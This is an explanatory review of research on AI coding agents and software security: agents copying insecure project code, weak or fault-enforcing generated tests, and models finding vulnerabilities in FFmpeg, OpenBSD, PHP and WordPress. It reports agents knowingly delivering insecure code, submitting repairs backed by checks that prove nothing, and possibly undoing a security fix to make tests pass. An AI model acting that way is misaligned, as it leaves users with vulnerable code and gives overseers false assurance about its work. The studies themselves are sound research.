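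Agents can also recognise a flaw after they have written it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same missing code and differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. For instance, that code might check the size of its input in one version but not in the other. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

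When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review the vulnerable solutions for bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked instead why the agents had written the code that way, the answer in 76.5% of cases was that the agents had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

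Asking an agent to review code for bugs hints that there may be one. The 69.9% figure also doesn't measure how often the agents would report a flaw in secure code. Still, it suggests that these agents often knew enough to spot the problem but didn't apply that knowledge while writing the code.

Models can make up plausible explanations for their behaviour afterwards, but the experiment supports this one, because changing only the similar code changed how often the agents wrote the flaw. Copying a project's conventions is usually good practice and helps code pass functional tests. It becomes dangerous when the agent treats existing code as evidence that an input is safe.

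In other cases the agent identifies the risk at the time. Some agents in Deng and colleagues' follow-up experiment acknowledged a danger and still delivered the insecure code.

### Planning, coding and testing in agents' logs

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of security thinking in the logs of agents working on SusVibes. They compared GPT 5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, both running in the mini-swe-agent harness. They included only solutions that passed the functional tests, so that the comparison would reflect security rather than general programming skill.

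GPT 5.6 Sol also labelled the logs. It read each log, including the commands and the final code, and marked three kinds of behaviour as present, absent or uncertain. It had to quote evidence from the log for each behaviour it marked as present.

| Behaviour | What counted | What did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Naming a risk specific to the task and intending to inspect, prevent or check it | General security advice, or a risk mentioned with no intended action |
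| Coding | Adding or restoring a protection in the program itself | Comments, imports, or changes only to tests |
| Testing | Writing or running a check aimed at security, or deliberately trying a hostile input | Running the ordinary test suite, or promising to test later |

In a second pass, the model compared each behaviour with the real fix, the hidden tests and the vulnerability record. A behaviour was "target-aligned" if it addressed the security property that the benchmark checks. For example, a test for path traversal in a task about stolen session cookies would be a security behaviour but not a target-aligned one. Partial or unsuccessful protections could still count.

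The second pass hid the test results and the models' names, which reduces the risk of bias. But GPT 5.6 Sol may still interpret its own style of writing more easily than Qwen's. Wang and colleagues automatically checked that the quotations were genuine, but this doesn't show that the labels were right. The second pass also couldn't recover anything the first had missed.

On tasks where both models produced working code, GPT 5.6 Sol showed all three target-aligned behaviours more often than Qwen, which was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively. Wang and colleagues then checked whether GPT 5.6 Sol's security advantage was greater on tasks where its advantage in these behaviours was greater.

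They also checked whether, among GPT 5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, the secure ones showed more of each behaviour. This avoids comparing two models that differ in many other ways. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Behaviour | Between the two models, target-aligned | Within GPT 5.6 Sol, target-aligned | Within GPT 5.6 Sol, any security behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.497 | 0.285 (0.111 to 0.443) | No clear association |
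| Coding | 0.652 | 0.469 (0.297 to 0.612) | −0.116 (−0.205 to 0.025) |
| Testing | 0.186 | 0.199 (0.010 to 0.359) | −0.194 (−0.298 to −0.065) |

A correlation of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match. For example, if half of all solutions are secure and half include a certain behaviour, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of solutions with the behaviour are secure, compared with 40% of those without it. At 0.47, the figures are about 73% and 27%.

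Coding has the strongest correlation in both comparisons, but this is nearly true by definition. The coding label records whether the program contains a protection for the relevant property, and the hidden tests check whether such a protection works. The correlation for planning is more interesting because planning usually comes before the code and doesn't guarantee a particular result.

The last column of the table counts all security behaviour, including target-aligned behaviour. None of the correlations in that column is clearly positive, and the one for testing is negative. An agent that performs many security checks may therefore be no safer if it never considers the threat that matters. Wang and colleagues warn that the negative correlation doesn't show that irrelevant testing is harmful. Agents may test more when a task looks dangerous, and such tasks may also be harder to get right.

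### Whether missing tests cause insecure code

Wang and colleagues attribute insecure code partly to a lack of security testing. They say less secure agents stop once the functional tests pass and ignore the remaining risks. That is plausible, but if missing tests were the main cause, secure solutions would likely include a relevant test much more often than insecure ones.

The observed association is weak. The correlation between testing and whether a solution is secure is about 0.19 in both comparisons, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in security. Within GPT 5.6 Sol, the interval nearly reaches zero.

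Even this small association may not come from the tests. An agent might realise that an attacker could insert a line break into a redirect address, so it writes code to remove line breaks and then a test to confirm that they are gone. If the test passes the first time, the solution is secure and includes a relevant test, but the agent would have written the same code without it. A test improves the program only if it fails and leads the agent to repair the code, and the correlations don't separate those cases from the rest.

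The correlation could also understate the value of testing. One reason is that a rare behaviour can't correlate strongly with a much more common outcome. Suppose that only 5% of solutions included a relevant test, that every one of those was secure, and that 30% of all solutions were secure. The correlation would be only 0.35, because most secure solutions would have no test.

The weak correlation may also reflect the quality of the tests. A test can earn the label by addressing the right property, even if it can't detect the flaw. For example, an agent might test a redirect with an unusual address that contains no line break, pass its own test and leave the flaw in place. If many of the tests were like this, the correlation would be poor evidence of what a good test could do.

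The logs therefore make it hard to treat missing tests as the main cause, though they don't show that missing tests are unimportant. Planning has a stronger association with security in both comparisons, which suggests that many failures begin earlier, when the agent doesn't think of the specific attack and so can't deliberately test for it. To settle the question directly, researchers could run the same agent on the same tasks, require a relevant security test in half of the runs, and record how often such a test fails and leads to a repair.

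### How Fable 5.1 noticed a missing login check

The Home Assistant task, which only Fable 5.1 solved securely on Endor Labs' leaderboard, gives an example of relevant planning. The agent had to restore the feature that lets users read the program's error log. The original code registered the log as a static file, which the web server sends unchanged. This is a simple way to publish a file, and it would pass a test that requests the log and checks its contents.

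According to Compagna, the agent spent its first 38 turns reading the tests and the code for the program's web interface, login checks and static file serving. At turn 24, after reading how the program serves static files, it noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check" (the login check for ordinary pages).

This observation contains most of a threat model. The log needs protection, the attacker is anyone who can reach the program over the network, and the attack is an ordinary request for the file. The login check should have been the trust boundary, but the static route bypassed it. Neither the feature request nor the single line of code that registers the file showed any of this.

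The agent made its first edit at turn 39. It served the log through a page that requires a login. It then ran the tests with and without its change, wrote a temporary test for an unusual case, and deleted that test before finishing. The session took 3.3 minutes. The agent made the decision that secured the code by reading how two parts of the program fitted together, before it ran any test.

The fix has been public for years, so the model could have remembered it. Compagna found no sign of this in the log, and the agent's code passes the file's location to the page differently from the official fix. However, the overall design is the same, and the two have a similarity score of 0.46, compared with 0.09 for html-sanitizer. The agent more likely worked out the fix independently, since the log records the observation and what the agent had just read, but it may have vaguely remembered where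 to look.

Compagna describes two other tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely, and the agent also read extensively before writing in those. It began to write at turn 29 for html-sanitizer, and after about 90 turns in a task from the Vyper compiler, where the secure version has to copy a list's contents before updating its recorded length. Compagna chose these cases because they succeeded, and doesn't report how much the agent read before its failures. Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls per task on the same benchmark, compared with 42 for Fable 5.1, but secured fewer tasks, so more activity is not enough by itself.

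## Writing tests that expose hidden faults

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models programs with known hidden faults and asked for tests that expose them. This measures how well a model can write such tests more directly than an agent's log, which can show only whether the model wrote a security test. The faults are ordinary programming mistakes, but exposing one takes the same three things as an adversarial test: a hypothesis about the fault, an input that reaches it and a correct expected result.

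### Programs that are almost right

The programs attempt 76 puzzles from the competitive programming sites LeetCode and AtCoder, where a short program must give exactly the right answer for every permitted input. Language models wrote the faulty solutions. Bansal and colleagues kept 173 that passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, with a median of 71%. They discarded programs that crashed or ran out of time, so each remaining fault shows up only as a wrong answer. About a third of the programs miss an edge case, and most of the others have a wrong condition or an off-by-one error. For comparison, each puzzle also has a human contestant's solution that passed every official test.

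Bansal and colleagues gave each model the puzzle and the faulty program, and told it that the program had a bug. The model had to supply one test, consisting of an input *x* and the output *y* that a correct program should give. They scored the tests on four measures.

| Measure | Condition | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | *x* obeys the puzzle's rules | 86.4% |
| Valid test | *x* is valid and *correct*(*x*) = *y* | 78.1% |
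| Separating input | *x* is valid and *faulty*(*x*) ≠ *correct*(*x*) | 63.8% |
| Fault-triggering test | *x* is valid, *correct*(*x*) = *y* and *faulty*(*x*) ≠ *y* | 61.3% |

Suppose a puzzle asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a non-empty list, and a faulty program starts its running maximum at zero. The program wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative, but is otherwise correct. An empty list would be an invalid input. The list 3, −1, 2 with the expected output 4 is a valid test, but it doesn't expose the fault because the faulty program also returns 4. For the list −2, −5, a correct program returns −2 and the faulty one returns 0, so this list with the expected output −2 is a fault-triggering test. If the test expected −7 instead, the input would still be suitable, but the expected output would be wrong.

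### Most failures came from the choice of input

A test meets the fourth condition exactly when it meets the second and third, so the averages can be split into five outcomes.

| What the model wrote | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A fault-triggering test | 61.3% |
| A separating input with the wrong expected output | 2.5% |
| A valid input with the right output, which the faulty program also gives | 16.8% |
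| A valid input on which the programs agree, with the wrong expected output | 5.8% |
| An invalid input | 13.6% |

The third outcome is probably the most misleading, because the test is correct and the faulty program passes it. In the fourth, the program handles that input correctly but fails the test, so a developer would look for a fault in the wrong place.

Bansal and colleagues report a loss of 22.6 points from valid inputs that did not separate the programs, which they call the fault hypothesis gap, and a loss of 8.3 points from valid inputs that came with the wrong output. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a summary of the research for general readers, puts the output loss at 2 points because it counts wrong outputs only for inputs that separate the programs. By either measure, choosing the input was harder than giving the correct output.

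The name "fault hypothesis gap" assumes that models fail because they guess the wrong fault, though. A model might suspect the right fault but construct an input that doesn't reach it, and the measure can't distinguish the two. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) offers some support for the name. It gave a model the description of a known bug and the patch that fixed it. The model's tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 5. The comparison is lopsided because people wrote the existing tests without knowing about the bugs, but it suggests that a model can often write a test that catches a fault once someone tells it what the fault is.

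Results also varied widely around the averages. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the experiment, wrote a fault-triggering test for 79.8% of the programs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest, did so for 26.0%. Flash-Lite produced more valid inputs than Opus (89.6% against 84.4%), but most of them missed the fault. Nearly all of Opus's valid inputs triggered it, and Opus gave the right output for every one that did. Opus failed more often by breaking the puzzle's rules than by guessing the fault wrongly. The rules were broken by 15.6% of its inputs, perhaps because a search for extreme cases sometimes goes past the permitted limits.

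In Bansal and colleagues' data, models that were better at solving the puzzles from scratch were usually also better at writing fault-triggering tests. The correlation across the 12 models is fairly strong, at about 0.80, or 0.64 without Flash-Lite, although the paper concludes that this testing skill "does not scale with general coding ability". There are clear exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 57.9% of the puzzles but exposed 70.5% of the faults, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% and exposed 68.8%.

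### Deciding whether there is a fault at all

In a second version of the experiment, the models did not know whether the program was faulty and had to write a test only if they thought it was. On average they recognised 71.4% of the faulty programs and wrote a fault-triggering test for 49.9%. Opus 4.6 fell by less than five points to 75.1%, but GPT-5 nano fell from 52.0% to 17.9%.

More than half of the failures came from accepting a faulty program as correct. Warning the model about the bug helps with only some of these. On programs that a model had wrongly accepted, it wrote a fault-triggering test 33.6% of the time when warned about the bug, compared with 71.2% on programs whose fault it had recognised. A model given only a general instruction to look for bugs would therefore probably still miss many of the hard ones.

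The recognition rate is a weak measure by itself, because the published percentages appear to cover only the faulty programs. A model that called every program faulty would score 100%. The combined score of 49.9% is harder to inflate because it also requires a working test, but neither figure measures how often the models would call correct code faulty.

### When a test misleads the repair

Bansal and colleagues then asked 11 of the models to repair faulty programs. The models succeeded 47.6% of the time when they knew only that there was a bug. With a test from the earlier experiment, which could be right or wrong, they succeeded 45.9% of the time. When they had to write and then use a new test, the rate fell to 41.6%.

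The loss probably occurs because a test that misses the fault misdirects the repair. When both the earlier test and the new one were good, models that wrote their own test succeeded 64.2% of the time, against 63.9% with no test, so the loss must come from cases where at least one of the tests was poor. This evidence is indirect, and Salesforce suggests that writing a test may also use up effort that a weaker model needs for the repair.

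The effect also varied between models. When required to write a test first, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 70.5% to 56.0%, GPT-5.2 lost one point and GPT-5 mini gained 2.5 points. Surprisingly, even good tests brought almost no benefit. In the cases just described, the earlier test lowered the success rate to 57.8%, so knowing one input that fails apparently doesn't help much in finding out why it fails.

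### From puzzles to attackers

VIBEPASS leaves out much of what makes security testing difficult. Its puzzles state exactly what the program must do, but the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications most often came from rules that nobody had stated. The expected result of each test is also a single value, whereas a sanitiser can have several secure outputs.

In other ways the experiment was harder than real work, because the models had to reason from a prompt and give one answer. A coding agent could write a slow but simple solution to the same puzzle, run it and the program under test on thousands of small inputs, and compare the outputs. This would probably find many of the off-by-one errors without the agent having to guess where they are.

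The models also date from early 2026, and the best ones have since improved at related tasks, so a new run would probably give higher scores. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment once. With 173 programs, a score near 80% is uncertain by about six points either way, so Opus 4.6's lead over the runner-up, GPT-5.2 Codex at 72.3%, could be partly luck.

A high score on VIBEPASS doesn't mean that a model writes secure code. Opus 4.6 did best, yet most of its working solutions on Endor Labs' leaderboard were insecure. The tasks are too different to compare directly. A particularly important difference is that, on the leaderboard, the model wasn't told that its code contained a flaw.

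### Expected results copied from the code

In the first VIBEPASS experiment, at most 2.5% of all tests combined a valid input with the faulty program's answer as the expected one. The puzzle defined the right answer, and the models had reason not to trust the program. Developers often ask for tests under the opposite conditions, after the code is written and before anyone suspects a fault.

A test whose expected result comes from the code can accept the code's bugs as correct behaviour, which is part of what testers call the oracle problem. The problem is older than language models. EvoSuite, a conventional tool that generates Java tests, assumes the current program is correct and bases its expected results on what the program does.

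Language models could in principle do better, because they can infer a programmer's intention from names and comments. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this with four models that are now old. They showed each model some Java code and an assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. With the whole class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of correct assertions when the code was correct but only 46.6% when the code contained a fault. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 55.2% to 39.0%. The models performed poorly either way, but the drop shows that they treated the code as evidence of what it ought to do. Replacing meaningful test and variable names with ones like "var0" lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by up to 15.4 points, so models do seem to use names as clues.

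Newer models have the same weakness when they write whole test suites. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks and had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, write tests for them. In one condition, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, as happens in vibe coding. In the other, it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description.

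Models that received both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults than models that received the code alone, which suggests that they made little use of the description when they also had the code. Having a model summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 from the description alone, but it found fewer faults with self-checking.

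The reason seems to be the tests' expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault, where the input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, from detecting it, where the test also identifies that behaviour as wrong. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. The tests written with access to the code triggered faults at least as often, but then accepted the wrong answer. Line coverage was similar in most conditions, usually above 95%, so a developer could not have spotted the problem from that figure.

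One remedy is to write the tests from the requirements and keep the code out of the prompt. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models do this for 10 real Java bugs, and the expected results in their tests agreed more with the requirement than with the program. However, Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty version with the repaired one, so it described the behaviour that had gone wrong. A feature request rarely describes the behaviour that a security test needs to check. If it says only that users should return to their previous page after logging in, tests based on it are unlikely to include a return address containing a line break.

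### Tests that protect the fault

Regression tests record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. A regression test that copies a fault can do further harm when someone tries to fix the program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this could happen in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects.

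Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 past changes to these projects and made small alterations to the code, such as reversing a comparison or changing a constant. They kept the alterations that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to get the test to run successfully on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each test on the correct code.

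| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Cannot tell them apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is wrong about both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the alteration reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings produced an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred. A person would probably have asked why the default settings didn't work.

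Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it, partly because of the procedure. A test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, and the model had to revise failing tests, so these tests survived only when it ran out of turns. Charoosaei and colleagues chose this rule because existing test generators work the same way. The share of tests that required wrong behaviour, between a twelfth and a sixth, is more informative than the ratio.

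Most of these tests would also have lasted. When the researchers carried each fault and its test forward through later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the pairs remained to the end, and nearly all the others disappeared only because someone had rewritten the faulty code. This isn't surprising, since nothing prompted anyone to change the fault or the test. But when a developer repairs the fault, the test fails, and it looks as if the repair has broken something. A coding agent whose goal is to make every test pass might then undo the repair, which would restore the vulnerability if the fault was a security flaw.

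The faults were artificial and Haiku is a small model, so the percentages may not apply to leading agents on real bugs. Even for these projects the uncertainty is wide. For example, the 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8.4% to 26.2%.

### Checks that pass with or without the repair

A stronger model repairing real bugs also relies on checks that prove little. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing 110 reported bugs in open-source projects, then repeated each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' repair.

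Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code. Such a check can usefully show that a repair hasn't broken something else, but it isn't evidence that the bug is gone. Another 14.5% failed on the original code but also failed on the developers' repair, so they would have rejected a correct solution. Only 39.5% failed on the original code and passed on both repairs.

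A run usually included several checks, and in 72.9% of ordinary runs at least one could detect the bug. But in 23.8% of runs the agent submitted a repair after one or more passing checks that would all have passed on the faulty program too. These agents had a written report of the bug. An agent adding a new feature has no report of any flaws, so its checks are probably even less likely to target them.

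Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether that check passed on the original code too. The share of runs with no useful check fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to consider what the check had shown. The share of successful repairs barely changed, from 65.9% in ordinary runs to 66.8%. The experiment couldn't show whether better tests produce better code, because the feedback changed the evidence in only about a tenth of runs and many of those repairs may have been right already, so any effect on success would have been small.

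### Recalling an attack and aiming one

None of these experiments involved hostile inputs. Tigulla and Vieira (2026) came closer in *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, where they asked models to write tests that would make two demonstration web shops fail. Each shop consists of microservices, small programs that run separately and exchange requests over a network. Given seven kinds of prompt, three open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters wrote 663 tests from descriptions of the shops' interfaces. A test counted as successful if the server replied with an internal error.

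Although none of the prompts mentioned security, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 each produced tests that put script code into a product ID, a standard way to test for cross-site scripting. Tigulla and Vieira suggest that the models learned such strings from security guides in their training data. None of the strings caused a failure, because the shops' input parsers rejected them before they reached the application's logic.

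An assistant can recall an attack string without a threat model. To aim the attack, a tester would find where the shop displays customer-supplied text, choose a field that accepts such text, and check whether the resulting page contains a working script. A product ID is a poor choice if the shop accepts only IDs in a fixed format. The tests also wrongly relied on server errors as their oracle. Successful cross-site scripting normally returns an ordinary page, so these tests would have reported nothing even if the attack had worked.

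Simple malformed inputs, unrelated to any known attack, caused more failures. Both shops returned internal errors for some malformed product IDs. In one of them, a tea shop, removing an item from the cart without logging in also caused an error. Only 3 of the 20 runs on that shop found this error, and all three used prompts that let the model choose the inputs. Prompts that listed ways to alter each field steered the models towards bad values and away from requests made in the wrong order or by the wrong user.

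The models also had trouble turning a rule into a test input. One rule in the prompts was to replace a value with "null", which in a web request can mean leaving the field out. All three models instead sent the field with an empty value, which makes the server fail in a different way. They left the field out only after Tigulla and Vieira added an example of each version.

In another run, Qwen2.5-Coder called the right parts of the tea shop but left out the line that checks for a server error, so every test passed regardless of the result. The model's review of its own draft didn't catch the omission. When given the list of rules and some examples, the same model triggered 5 of the shop's 9 known failures, the joint highest for a single run. Tigulla and Vieira attribute the difference to a lack of "adversarial intent" in a model trained to write working code. This may be part of the reason,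 but they ran each combination only once, and the other two models included the check under the same prompt.

The models in this study are small and well behind current ones, and the results for the second shop are doubtful because two of its services timed out on every request. The tea shop's 9 failures include only those that at least one run triggered, so all the models may have missed others. The attack strings are still a useful warning that an agent's test file full of familiar attacks can look thorough to a reviewer even when none of the inputs could have reached a flaw and none of the checks would have detected one.

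## Finding flaws when told to attack

The small models that Tigulla and Vieira tested could recall attacks but could not apply them to a particular target. Leading models do much better when given a real program's source code and asked to find its security flaws. In 2026 they found serious flaws that human reviewers and fuzzers had missed for years, which is the strongest evidence so far that language models can reason about attackers.

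### Old flaws in heavily tested software

FFmpeg, a free library for reading and writing video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. A programmer made the original mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

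Running the line was not enough to reveal the flaw, because the line misbehaves only under a condition that ordinary video never comes close to meeting. Random changes to a video file are very unlikely to produce that condition, but someone who reads the code can notice that it is possible. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

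The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. The developers of both programs have since fixed these flaws.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model in Claude Code, in a container with no internet access, and essentially asked it, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check. Each agent started from a different file so that hundreds of them would not all report the same flaw. Another agent then judged whether each report was real and important, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before Anthropic contacted the developers.

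To decide where to start, the model ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins would get a 5, while one that only defines constants would get a 1. The ranking is in effect a rough threat model, because the top-ranked files sit at a trust boundary.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and about $10,000.

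Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits from impressive results. It reported thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but outsiders could not check most of them because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of its findings when it published. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The flaws that Anthropic named are stronger evidence, because the developers accepted and fixed them. The model could not have memorised these flaws, since nobody had published them.

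*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic account of Opus 4.6 finding high-severity flaws in other projects that fuzzers had tested for years.

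### PHP and WordPress

The discovery with the widest effect came in October 2026 and was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two memory flaws, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP. The security company Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes.

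*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls this one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. It is less clear how much credit the models deserve. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, but said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Two teams found the same flaw within weeks, which suggests that the result was repeatable, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol and may have benefited from the same strengths of that model.

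OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, when users could not yet protect themselves. The attempt came about two months after Calif's discovery, so the researchers may well have been first.

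In July, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way for an anonymous visitor to take over a default installation of WordPress, a program for running websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that Kues removed the version history from the source code so that the model could not cheat. The task specified the level of access to achieve and required at least six hours of work, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The search took just over ten hours and cost about $25. As with OpenBSD, this is the cost of one successful run, and the full cost of finding a flaw would include any searches that failed.

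### SWE-Test: reaching one branch

Success stories like these rarely show how often a search fails, or at what step. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied one part of the search under controlled conditions. An agent received the source code of a real C or C++ program and the location of one branch deep inside it. A branch is a path that a program can take after testing a condition. The agent had to supply an input that would make the program take that path.

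The 60 tasks come from 16 programs, including PHP, the encryption library OpenSSL and the download tool cURL. To create them, Shi and colleagues ran a fuzzer on each program and looked for inputs that reached a new branch. They saved each of these branches as a task and hid the input that reached it. Every task therefore has at least one solution, but there is no public fix that a model could have memorized.

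An attempt scores 2 if the program takes the branch and 1 if it only reaches the function containing the branch. Attempts that don't reach the function score between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the route they followed. In one version of the test, the agent could try inputs and see their scores before submitting a final answer. In the other, it had to work from the source code without this feedback.

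Seven models attempted all 60 tasks in both versions, with Claude Code as the harness. The table combines their 420 attempts at each version.

| Result of the attempt | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the right function | 37.4% | 24.8% |
| Reached the function but not the branch | 43.3% | 38.8% |
| Took the branch | 19.3% | 36.4% |

The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded on 50.0% of tasks without feedback and 55.0% with it. Feedback helped some weaker models much more, raising both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 from 8.3% to 35.0%.

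### Why the input was harder than the route

With feedback, 48.4% of the attempts that reached the right function also took the branch, compared with 30.8% without feedback. Shi and colleagues conclude that working out which conditions the input must satisfy is a bigger obstacle than finding the relevant code.

A likely reason is that an agent can read the route to a branch from source code more easily than it can work out the input needed to reach it. Each function calls the next by name, so the agent can follow the calls from file to file. But the condition that guards the branch may depend on several values that earlier functions calculated from different parts of the input. The agent then has to work backwards through all of those calculations to find one input that produces every value at once, and it can get one of the values wrong even if it understands exactly what the branch does.

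Shi and colleagues measured where attempts stopped, but not why. The two stages also overlap, because an input must pass many earlier checks before it reaches the right function. The pattern also varied between programs. In tasks from an SQL parser, 82% of attempts with feedback never reached the function, while in tasks from a web-address parser, every attempt reached it and then failed at the branch.

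In VIBEPASS, too, models lost more points by choosing inputs that missed the fault than by giving the wrong expected output. SWE-Test makes one part of the job easier by telling the agent what to target, and it automatically decides whether the input succeeded. An agent looking for a real flaw has to choose the target itself, and reaching the right line may not be enough, as the five million harmless runs in FFmpeg show.

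The scores are a poor guide to what leading models can do. Shi and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and used Claude Code and Codex only as harnesses for Chinese models. They gave each model one attempt per task, mostly at its default level of reasoning effort. Raising that level increased GLM-5.1's success rate with feedback from 23.3% to 38.3%. The harness mattered at least as much. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 30.0% of the feedback tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in its maker's own harness and 1.7% in Codex.

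### Searches without a fixed target

Shi and colleagues also let five models search freely for bugs in 11 programs, for 12 hours each. The models started with inputs a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, so they had to look beyond what ordinary fuzzing reaches quickly. Together they found 13 distinct bugs in six of the programs, and the researchers confirmed every bug by hand. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven of them and Qwen3.7-Max found none.

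None of the five found a bug in PHP. The October fixes covered four series of PHP releases, so the version they searched may well have contained the two critical flaws, though their inputs may not have been able to reach them. Finding no bugs is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on a similar open search. Each of the 77 challenges contains a version of an open-source project with at least one known bug. The agent receives the source code and a small test program that passes inputs to the project, but no description of the bug. It sees the output of each run and has 100 turns or 30 minutes to cause as many different crashes as it can. Any reproducible crash in the project or a library it uses counts, even if it is unrelated to the known bug.

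| Model | Challenges with at least one crash |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 of 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 of 77 |

All three models failed on thirteen challenges. On four others, Sonnet 4.6 caused a crash and Opus 4.8 found nothing. Opus often gave up early, using a median of 51 turns even though the prompt asked for a thorough search. It might have found more if it had continued.

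Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the 77 projects, but some of those crashes could have come from bugs other than the known ones. Many crashes are also not serious security flaws. Only 45 of the 77 known bugs involve memory safety, and most of the rest make a program stop or use too many resources. The known bugs all come from public reports, so the models may have memorized some of them, although they had no network access during the test.

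Progress on related tasks has been fast. In *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents received a description of a known flaw and had to produce an input that triggered it. The best agent succeeded 18.0% of the time. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, another benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities, and that a version for security work scored 85.6%. The tasks are different, so the gap between these scores is only a rough guide to how much models improved.

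### Why a model can find flaws and still write them

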